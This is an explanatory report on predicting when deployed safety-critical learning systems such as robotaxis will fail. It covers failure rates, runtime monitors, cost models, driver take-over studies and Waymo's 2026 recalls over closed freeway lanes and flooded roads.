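# Predicting when deployed safety-critical learning systems will fail

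## What does it mean to predict when a learning system will fail?

In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, according to a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November, after a software fix, it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

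Predicting when a deployed learning system will fail is a problem in safety engineering. A learning system gets at least part of its behaviour from a model that engineers fit to data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The system is safety-critical if its errors can injure people, as they can in a car, an aircraft, a surgical robot or a clinical diagnostic tool. The problem concerns failures that engineers have already identified and can describe, but whose next occurrence they usually cannot predict.

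Engineers call a describable way of going wrong a *failure mode*, such as driving into a closed lane or overlooking a tumour on a scan. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in the world that can bring about a failure mode, such as a row of cones across a lane. The term comes from ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization, which gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway (ISO, 2022). The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the confusion, and the system's poor perception is a separate factor. A failure requires both, so a car's weakness in recognising cones has no effect until the car encounters some.

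The *operating domain* (the standard's term is "operational design domain") is the set of conditions in which a system may operate, for example freeways in dry weather. The *operational profile* records how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Two robotaxi fleets can have the same operating domain but different profiles, if one often drives on freeways at night and the other rarely leaves the city centre. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes models that were trained on images from particular MRI scanners and lost accuracy on images from other machines. It also describes a drone that beat a Swiss racing champion by half a second, then lost easily to human pilots after the organisers changed the track slightly.

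### Three meanings of "when"

The question "when will it fail?" can ask how often, under which conditions, or at which moment.

Predicting how often a system will fail means estimating its *failure rate*, the average number of failures per mile, hour or use, such as one wrong diagnosis per 2,000 scans. Reliability estimation derives the rate from the number of failures, which may be zero, that engineers count in testing or operation. When failures are too rare to count, rare-event forecasting extrapolates from a smaller test. A company or regulator can then compare the rate with a target. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives civil aviation's target for catastrophic failure conditions as fewer than one in a billion hours.

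Predicting the conditions under which a system will fail means identifying a region of inputs. Formal verification can do this by proving mathematically that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined region. Engineers can also map the region by testing, which takes less work but proves less. *When and How Severely* (2026), a preprint on driving models, sets a separate limit on sensor noise for each of six driving scenarios. A single limit of 50 on the preprint's noise scale was stricter than necessary in four of them. An operator can use this information to keep the system out of the bad region, or to allow it in places where a cruder limit would have barred it.

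To predict the moment of failure, a component called a *runtime monitor* can watch the system in operation and raise an alarm when failure seems likely, for instance when a car's camera and laser scanner disagree about what lies ahead. The monitor's *lead time* is the interval between the alarm and the failure. If the alarm sounds three seconds before the car crosses the cones, the lead time is three seconds. The *false alarm rate* is the share of failure-free cases in which the monitor raises an alarm anyway, so alarms on two of 100 trips without a failure make a rate of 2%. After an alarm, the system can switch to a *fallback*, a simpler, trusted behaviour such as pulling over and stopping.

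A monitor usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the alarm sounds. *Conformal calibration* uses past cases to set a threshold whose error rate has a proven bound, provided that new cases resemble the past ones. Suppose an engineer has the highest score from each of 99 uneventful trips and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest. If the next uneventful trip is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

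None of these answers can replace the others. A car cannot use a failure rate to decide whether to brake now. A proof about a region of inputs cannot be used to estimate how often the system will fail unless someone knows how often real inputs fall outside that region, which depends on the operational profile. People deciding whether to deploy a system usually have some evidence of each kind and present it in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a safety case for a campus shuttle might use braking tests, a record of past operation and an account of what the shuttle does when a sensor fails to support the claim that it is safe below 15 miles per hour.

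### From a closed lane to a failure rate

Since a failure needs both a triggering condition and a system that mishandles it, the rate is a product:

failure rate = rate of meeting the triggering condition × probability of failing once it is met

Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 50,000 miles and drives into one in 200 of them, or one every 10 million miles on average. A single car might never do this in its working life, but a fleet that covers 2 million miles a week will do it once every five weeks on average.

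Engineers learn how often the car meets a closed lane from road records and fleet data, and they can lower that rate by routing cars around roadworks. They learn how often the car fails at a closed lane by testing it on a track or in simulation, and they lower that rate by improving the software. A test team that stages 2,000 closed lanes can expect to see ten failures without driving 100 million miles, as long as the staged lanes resemble the real ones.

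That proviso matters because the factors are often linked. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) note that triggering conditions are generally not independent of the scenarios in which they occur, and that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence when they base an argument on how often a scenario occurs. Suppose that half of the closed lanes in the example occur at night, and that the car mishandles one in 400 by day and three in 400 by night. The average is still one in 200. A team that tested only by day would measure one in 400 and predict a failure every 20 million miles, which is half the true rate. If the operator later moved the whole fleet to night work, the failure rate would rise by half, even if the car stayed the same and closed lanes were no more common at night.

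A failure also does not always injure someone. In the risk model of ISO 21448, as Putze and colleagues describe it, the chance of meeting a triggering condition ("occurrence") is one of four factors. The others are exposure (whether the car is in a situation where its behaviour can hurt someone), controllability (whether someone can still avert the harm) and severity. In their example, a truck carries plates of ice on its roof. The car behind can barely observe the load, so it does not increase its distance, which is hazardous behaviour even if the ice never falls. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, the invented car drives into a closed lane once in 400,000 hours. That rate is 2,500 times the aviation ceiling, but the ceiling applies to catastrophes, and most wrong turns into an empty lane are not catastrophic.

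Before failures can be predicted, someone has to decide what counts as one. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019), writing mainly about hardware in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, call this the subjective part of reliability work. They note that measurement can show that a fault reaches a system's output, but people must still judge whether the result is a failure and how serious it is. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448, the standard for automated driving, uses "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it, even though several of its other definitions rest on the term. Two companies could therefore both comply with the standard and count different things as failures. If a car edges past the first cone and backs out, one company may log a failure and the other nothing, so their failure rates would not be comparable.

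### Why a known rate leaves the moment open

The simplest model of random failures assumes a constant rate and failures that occur independently of one another. It is known as the Poisson model. With a failure rate λ and a period t, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

For the invented fleet, λ is 0.2 per week, so λt equals 1 over five weeks. The probability of no failure is e^(−1), or 37%. The probability of exactly one failure is also 37%, leaving 26% for two or more. Counting closed lanes gives the same probability of no failure, because the fleet meets about 200 of them in five weeks and handles each correctly with probability 0.995, and 0.995^200 is also 0.37.

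The *survival function* gives the probability that no failure has occurred by a given time. Here it is e^(−λt), which is 82% after one week, 37% after five and 14% after ten. (Writers on risk scores use the same name for the share of inputs that score above a given value, for example one image in 1,000 above a score of 0.9.) The *hazard rate* is the rate of failure at a given moment for a system that has not failed until then. In the Poisson model it is constant, so the fleet's hazard rate is 0.2 per week on the first day and still 0.2 per week after two months without a failure. This also means that after five weeks without a failure, the average wait for the next one is another five weeks. In practice, hazard rates can change with season, wear or software.

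So an engineer who knows this fleet's failure rate exactly would put the chance of a failure at just under 3% every day. Forecasting "no failure today" every day would be correct on about 97 days in 100 but would miss every failure.

Predicting when a system will fail requires information about its current situation. Over an average mile, the car's chance of failing is one in 10 million, but once a closed lane comes into view, it is one in 200. A monitor could anticipate much of this increase using a map of planned roadworks, but an alarm at every closed lane would be unnecessary 199 times in 200. To do better, the monitor needs some sign that distinguishes the closed lane the car is about to misread from the many it reads correctly.

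The Poisson model's weak point for fleets is its assumption that failures are independent. All the cars run the same software and may pass the same roadworks, so their failures can cluster in time. According to NHTSA's record, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Such clustering can make quiet periods longer and bad days worse without changing the long-run average.

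So far we have assumed that the failure rate is known. In practice, engineers face both randomness in the world and uncertainty about the rate itself, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose they know only that the car mishandles either one closed lane in 1,000 or nine in 1,000, and consider both equally likely. The average rate is still one in 200, and the expected number of failures in five weeks is still one. But the chance of five weeks without a failure is now 49% instead of 37%, because such a run could come from luck or from a good car. If the five weeks do pass without a failure, the probability that they have the better car rises from 50% to 83%. More data can reduce uncertainty about the rate, but it can't remove the randomness in when failures occur.

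### What learned components change

Engineers can read older safety-critical software to look for faults. For example, they can compare a hand-written braking rule with its specification and find the case that the programmer forgot. They cannot check a neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of fitted numbers, and nobody has written down what it treats as a closed lane. According to Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, learned components may therefore react unpredictably to new events and may behave inconsistently on similar inputs. This inconsistency makes it hard to identify the conditions in which a system fails, since success with cones ten metres apart does not guarantee success with cones eleven metres apart.

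Learned models can also be confidently wrong. A classifier typically gives each answer a score, which can be high even when the answer is false. The National Academies cite systems that confidently put non-existent information into a medical summary. By contrast, before an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its perception system wavered between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. A monitor could notice such wavering, but a steady, confident mistake would give it much less evidence of a problem.

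Retraining makes the rate hard to estimate. The figure of one in 200 applies to only one version of the model. If a team retrains the model on more pictures of cones, the new version may do better with cones and worse with barrels, and the old count describes software that is no longer on the road. The invented fleet would take about 50 weeks to have ten failures. At that rate, a company that releases a new model every month would never record ten failures from any one version, so it has to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

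### Known and unknown hazards

Road-vehicle engineers distinguish two sources of danger. One is a malfunction, such as a broken camera cable, which the older standard ISO 26262 covers. The other is a weakness that causes danger even when nothing is broken, such as software that misreads traffic cones although the camera works as designed. ISO 21448 covers these weaknesses under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and ISO considers them particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

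The standard divides driving scenarios within the operating domain by whether developers know of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. The numbering below follows Patel and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | An open lane in light traffic |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A lane closed by cones, which the car sometimes enters |
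| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A temporary sign that no engineer has listed and the car misreads |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A carnival float that no engineer has listed and the car passes safely |

Predicting known failures belongs to Area 2, where developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of the scenarios and reduce it to an acceptable level. For Area 3, they must show by statistical testing that the scenarios still undiscovered are rare or mild enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario in Area 2 can pose more risk than a thousand very rare ones in Area 3. Reichenbächer and colleagues also infer that developers have to know how probable the known hazardous scenarios are, since the standard uses that probability to assess the remaining risk.

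The division changes after release, as monitoring in the field moves newly discovered scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. ISO 21448 also requires a process for this monitoring, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists it among the standard's main activities. The division is also blurred because scenario descriptions are coarse. "Closed lane" covers cones, barrels, arrow boards and a police car parked across the road, and a car may handle nearly all of them but fail on one combination that nobody has tried. Its engineers then know the failure mode but only some of its triggering conditions, so they cannot be sure of either factor in the product.

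## Why does the timing of a known failure matter?

A robotaxi company that knows its cars sometimes drive into closed lanes can try to fix the software. Until the fix works, it has to run the fleet with the weakness, and its options depend on how well it can foresee the next failure. If it knows the failures happen on certain roads at night, it can keep the cars off those roads then. If it knows which hours will be bad, it can put more people on duty to help the cars remotely. If a monitor gives a few seconds' warning, the car can switch to a fallback and stop. A company that can foresee none of this must either take a precaution on every trip, such as driving slowly everywhere, or accept the losses.

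Precautions cost money each time a company takes them. When failures are rare, a company that takes them on every trip spends nearly all of that money on trips that would have gone well anyway. Better predictions of when the system will fail let the company spend the money on trips where precautions would prevent a failure.

Candea made this argument about conventional programs in *Predictable Software* in 2004. If a web server leaks memory at a constant rate, its administrator can reboot it shortly before the predicted crash, which turns an unplanned outage into a planned one. If the crashes are unpredictable, the administrator has to buy and manage spare capacity instead. Candea would even accept a worse average in exchange for regularity. He compares a service that recovers from outages in six seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, to one that always takes eight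 seconds, which he gives as the limit of web users' patience. If the faster service's recovery times follow a bell curve, about one in five of its outages exceeds that limit, while the slower service never exceeds it.

The leaking server is an easy case because the administrator can watch the memory run out, but a car that misreads cones has no comparable measurement to show when it is close to failing.

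### A cost model

The numbers in this model are invented. A system fails on one of every 10,000 trips, and each failure costs $1,000,000. A precaution costs $50 per trip and always prevents the failure.

| What the operator can foresee | What it does | Expected cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Only the failure rate | Accepts the losses | $100 |
| Only the failure rate | Takes the precaution on every trip | $50 |
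| The triggering condition, present on 1% of trips | Takes the precaution on those trips | $0.50 |
| Exactly which trips will fail | Takes the precaution on those trips | $0.005 |

The $100 is the loss multiplied by its probability. With a perfect warning, the operator pays $50 once in 10,000 trips, or half a cent per trip. The third row adds the assumption that every failure happens under an identifiable condition, present on 1% of trips. Knowing when that condition is present saves $49.50 per trip, compared with $49.995 for a perfect warning. So an operator can get most of the benefit without predicting the moment of failure if the condition is uncommon. If it were present on half of all trips, the cost would be $25 per trip.

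In general, with failure probability p, loss L and precaution cost c, an operator that knows only the rate pays whichever is smaller, pL or c. With a perfect warning it pays pc, so the warning is worth

min(pL, c) − pc

Constant precaution is cheaper for the operator than accepting the losses only when p is greater than c/L, which is one in 20,000 here. Below that rate, the rarer failures are, the less a warning is worth. If one trip in a million fails, even a perfect warning is worth less than $1 per trip.

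The model assumes that every failure is equally harmful and that warnings are free, early enough and never wrong, whereas real monitors miss failures and raise false alarms. It also assumes that the precaution is harmless, although a car that stops on a freeway creates a hazard. Finally, it assumes that one party bears both the expense and the harm, when in practice the company pays for the precaution and a pedestrian may suffer the injury.

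The assumption that the precaution always works matters most. If it prevents only nine failures in ten, the cost with a perfect warning rises from half a cent to just over $10 per trip, nearly all of it from failures that happen despite the warning. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, describes a failure of this kind in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). In San Francisco in late 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. According to Cummings, the robotaxi's software predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead, but the car sped up as it approached and did not sound its horn.

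### People who must step in

In many systems, the precaution is for a person to take over. Partly automated cars, for example, hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits, so the value of a warning depends on how quickly and how well the driver responds.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They defined take-over time as the interval between an alert, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 80 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest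 came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it probably shows how long people take when they are not rushed.

In comparisons within studies, drivers who could anticipate the request, for example from a schedule or from the traffic, took over about half a second sooner, although this result rests on five or fewer studies. Drivers were one second faster at their second take-over than at their first. Those holding a device, such as a phone, were 1.33 seconds slower than those who were not.

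A manufacturer cannot determine from these averages how much warning is enough. As Zhang and colleagues point out, crash risk depends on the slowest responses, and the reported means leave out participants who never reacted. The 1.45 seconds is also a spread between group averages, and individual drivers differ more than that. Simulators may also distort the times, because participants are not in danger.

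*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a newer review of 100 articles, supports several of these cautions. It reports that take-over times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a warning designed for the average driver leaves many drivers short of time. It also cites an analysis of 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average take-over times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies.

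Earlier warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve once drivers have more time than they need but get worse again when the warning comes much too early, partly because a driver may take a very early warning for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The car would then have to forecast the driver's behaviour as well as its own limits.

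Drivers who respond quickly can still respond badly. Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* and found that shorter take-over times went together with harsher acceleration and more variable lane-keeping. Urgency may explain this correlation, since drivers tend to react quickly and roughly when a crash is close.

If nobody can say when the system will need help, someone has to watch it all the time, and people do this badly. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings says her team measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. It fell after about 20 minutes on average, even though the participants were doing the driving. Remote supervisors have similar difficulties. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her comparison with drone crews, who were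 bored when little happened and overloaded when many aircraft needed attention at once. It also reports that a Waymo operator told a car to turn left at a light that had already turned red but was still yellow on the delayed video feed. Constant human supervision is therefore a weaker precaution than the one in the cost model, and it becomes weaker the longer nothing goes wrong.

### Errors that people can learn to expect

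People who work with a system can sometimes predict for themselves when it will fail. A radiologist who has noticed that a program misreads scans of patients with metal implants will check those scans more carefully.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Beyond Accuracy*. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser judged whether objects on a production line were defective. In each round, a worker could accept the advice or do the work without it, and accepting wrong advice cost money. Workers were not told when the adviser would be wrong, but they saw the result of each round and could look for a pattern. For some groups, the adviser's errors followed a simple rule based on an object's visible features. For others, the rule had more conditions, or the adviser erred only some of the time when the rule applied. Workers earned more when the rule was simple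 and the errors followed it consistently.

In a companion paper on software updates from the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate adviser can make the team worse if its new errors fall where people have learned to trust it. A company that retrains its model every month can therefore lower its failure rate and still make the failures harder to predict. The game was a favourable setting, however, because the researchers had designed the error patterns to be learnable. Players also got feedback within seconds, whereas a clinician may wait months to find out that a program missed a tumour.

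Language models offer a less artificial test. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2024) tested three families of models on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. The models failed more often on questions that people considered harder, so human expectations were of some use in predicting failures. But the paper found no level of difficulty at which users could rely on the answers without checking them. Newer models declined fewer questions than earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the models' answers frequently accepted wrong ones.

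Those results describe models up to GPT-4, which newer systems have long since replaced, so the error rates are out of date. Research on predicting the errors has also advanced. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated test questions on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning each demanded. Using these ratings and a model's past results, they predicted its success on individual questions better than the alternative predictors they tried, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. A statistical tool can therefore find regularities in the errors, but a user without the tool may not be able to.

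### Would a lower failure rate be enough?

One objection to this focus on timing is that how often a system fails and how much harm it does matter more. The cost model partly supports this. If engineers reduce the failure rate from one in 10,000 trips to one in 100,000, the operator can drop the precaution and accept an average loss of $10 per trip. That saves $40 of the nearly $50 that a perfect warning would save, without any prediction. Engineers get the same result by reducing the damage per failure to $100,000, for instance by lowering the car's speed. A lower speed also protects people from failures that nobody has thought of, which a warning about closed lanes can't do.

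Failures are also easier to budget for when an operator runs many trips. An operator that runs 10 million trips a year at the original rate expects 1,000 failures. If they are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, so the yearly total will rarely be more than 6% or 7% away from the average. The operator can budget for that total without knowing which trips will fail. A small operator with 10,000 trips expects one failure a year and may easily have none or three, but it can buy insurance from a company that pools the risk across many operators.

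In the model, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 per trip to cover its claims, twice the price of constant precaution. Insurance also pays for harm without preventing it. That may be acceptable for dented bumpers, but a hospital could hardly defend a diagnostic tool by saying it had insured against missed tumours.

The averaging also depends on cars failing independently, which is doubtful when they all run the same model. Suppose each event makes m cars fail at once. The expected number of failures is still 1,000 a year, but the standard deviation becomes √(1,000 × m). With batches of 100, it is 316 failures, or 32% of the average. If each event affects every car, the batches grow in proportion to the fleet, and a larger fleet does not reduce the variation relative to the average.

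Real copies with the same weakness fail together only when they also share a trigger. A thousand cars that misread the same arrangement of cones will mostly encounter it on different streets and days, so their failures will be spread out almost as if they were independent. The seven Waymo cars that entered construction zones on the same day may have shared a trigger.

The best-known cases of cars stopping together had causes outside the driving model. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes a traffic jam of 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company's operations centre. Cummings writes in Physics Today that during a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped and gridlocked the city while they waited for their remote operators. Cars with 20 different driving models might also have stopped if they had relied on the same connection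 or staff. These incidents show that fleets can fail together, but they are weak evidence that identical models are the reason.

Identical copies share the uncertainty about how good the model is. If the true failure rate is equally likely to be a fifth of the estimate or nine-fifths of it, the large operator will have either about 200 failures a year or about 1,800, and adding more cars with the same model cannot average this out. After a few weeks of claims, the insurer will know which rate is right and can adjust its price.

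The objection therefore holds when failures are scattered, losses are moderate, and the failure rate is well measured. It is weaker when many cars depend on the same people. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars needs remote help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten cars need help at once, and 20 operators are enough more than 99% of the time. In a power outage, all 1,000 may need help within minutes, and the company could not have predicted from the long-run average that it would need more staff that evening.

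### Cummings on brittle systems and latent failures

Cummings doubts that developers know enough about their systems' failure modes to predict failures. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She attributes this brittleness to a lack of top-down reasoning. A learned vision system builds its picture of the world from edges and patterns, whereas a person also uses expectations to fill gaps. A driver who sees snow over half a lane marking, for example, infers where the rest of the line runs. Cummings illustrates the difference with a driverless shuttle that crashed because it did not recognize that a truck ahead was slowly backing up and that the truck's driver expected the shuttle to give way.

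More training images can fix the cases engineers know about, but Cummings questions how far this can go, since each new sensor and set of conditions requires more data. Writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2023, after advising NHTSA, she argued that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning. A driver's mistake is apparent immediately, but a developer's stays hidden until circumstances expose it, and she considers these latent errors much harder to mitigate.

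Her February 2026 report supports this with crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023. Cummings attributes half of them to possible false detections, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there and is hit from behind. Another third followed unexpected actions by other road users. By her account, before deployment developers had anticipated only the types of failure behind the remaining 17%. If that is right, a forecast based on the failure modes known before launch would have missed most of the crashes.

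The figures are less certain than the conclusion. The word "possible" is important in the largest category, because a car that brakes for a good reason can also be hit from behind. Cummings compares the automated cars with human-driven ones, for which about 30% of crashes are of this type. The comparison suggests that automated cars differ in some way, but it doesn't show how many of the obstacles were imaginary. The data are also three years old and date from when Cruise still operated.

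Cummings recommends physical testing because she believes that developers who rely only on simulation may never discover latent failures. The 2026 report applies this to AI in weapons generally and favors strict testing over outright bans. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* instead calls for a ban on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in weapon control until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. The two positions are compatible if the ban is read as a temporary exception for one technology. Cummings does not specify an acceptable error rate for lifting the ban.

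In September 2026 she told Physics Today that neural networks are nondeterministic by design, and noted that a language model can give different answers to the same question. Her description fits chatbots, which usually generate words partly at random, but not most perception software. A trained vision network normally gives the same output for exactly the same image, so engineers can replay a recorded failure as often as they like. On the road, though, the light, the angle and the traffic are never quite the same twice. Her team drove cars with driver-assistance systems at an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, repeated the test a couple of hundred times, and found that one system on the market could not reliably detect the dummy.

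## What have known failures in deployed systems looked like?

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has stopped them twice since, both times after its cars drove into lanes closed for construction. The company's recall filings give dates for many of these events and describe its responses, so outsiders can follow what the company knew and when.

### A flooded road in April

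On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. Because the car perceived the danger correctly but responded wrongly, a monitor that checked only its perception would have had no error to detect.

The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This interim measure made the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road, but it did not make them more likely to stop if they did. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

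The April restriction apparently did not go far enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The restriction concerned faster roads, so it may not have covered some of those streets.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

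The earliest freeway event in Waymo's June filing with NHTSA took place in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more followed there on 19 April. All six cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had operational measures in place to make the fleet more aware of closures.

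On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, a car might identify the cones correctly and still drive between them, for instance to get away from a vehicle that was braking hard. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone that month, despite signs and lights all around, and that police chased it.

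The failure mode was the same in both cities, but the triggering conditions differed. Better handling of ramp signs in Phoenix would not necessarily help a car that encounters a gap in a row of cones near San Francisco.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. In its original recall filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, the company promised software improvements and said it would report when it had deployed them. According to the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to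 let remote staff give more help.

Public rides resumed in Phoenix about a month later, on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Gizmodo quotes a company statement that the service would include "areas with construction".

### Eleven more in the autumn

The June remedy was therefore in place well before October. Waymo's cars still had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next recall, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From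 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more Waymo cars entered freeway lanes marked closed with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV publicly cited only the events of 5 and 6 November and 18 May (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), so it is unclear whether the entries of 9 November played a part. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of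 the month it still had no final fix, and its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, but this timing does not show why the action fell short. The June software may have worked for the cone arrangements engineers had studied and failed on others, or a later update may have undone part of the fix.

Waymo's update to fix a problem with school buses may not have worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars could stop for a bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, after it had updated all the affected cars. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

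### What Waymo could foresee

The table sets out what the public record shows for each failure by the time Waymo or the DMV acted.

| | Flooded road (20 April) | Construction zones (19 May) | Closed lanes (11 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Slows for deep water but does not stop | Enters a construction zone and drives at speed | Enters a closed lane and keeps driving |
| Known conditions | Faster roads in places and weather with a flood risk | Signs at closed ramps; cones, sometimes with another hazard nearby | Lanes closed by cones |
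| How often | One event, exposure unknown | 13 entries, exposure unknown | 11 entries, exposure unknown |
| Warning before the failure | The car detected the water | None on record | None on record |

By late April, Waymo knew the failure mode on freeways and some of its conditions. It could count the entries. It may also have known how many closed lanes its cars had passed safely, but it has not published that number. The filings contain no evidence that it could predict an individual entry. NHTSA's form has a field for any warning that can occur, which Waymo left blank in both the flood and the June filings. This is only weak evidence that the failures came without warning, because the field makes most sense for cars with human drivers, who might notice a noise or a dashboard light.

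The 13 spring entries fell on three days. If they had been independent failures spread at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, they would have fallen on about 11 different days on average. Waymo's freeway restriction removed some of those days, but even with only 15 days of driving, the average would be about nine. The most likely explanation is that several cars failed at the same closure.

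If so, the first car to enter a closure was a warning for the rest of the fleet. Waymo could in principle have cleared the area after the first entry on each of the three days, which would have prevented up to ten of the 13 entries. The number could be lower because the filing doesn't give the times or exact places, and several cars may have entered within a minute of each other or at different sites.

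Waymo's quickest responses all kept cars away from the triggering condition while engineers worked on the software. A broad restriction takes little foresight, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. A narrower restriction preserves more of the service, but the operator has to know where the closures are. Planned roadworks appear in schedules, but a crew may set out cones after a crash before any map shows the closure. The 6 November restriction was a narrower one, and it did not prevent the three entries on 9 November.

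Keeping cars away from closed lanes also limits Waymo's evidence about whether new software handles those lanes better. Waymo has continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety. These tests can supply some of that evidence, but each car needs a person in it.

### The overall crash record

According to Waymo's crash statistics, its fleet is much safer than human drivers. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury as a result. Potter cites the company's claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but gives no margins of error.

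*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, divides the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA by the company's own mileage figures. It then compares the result with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Their data end in January 2025, ten months before public freeway service began, so the data are almost no help in judging how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

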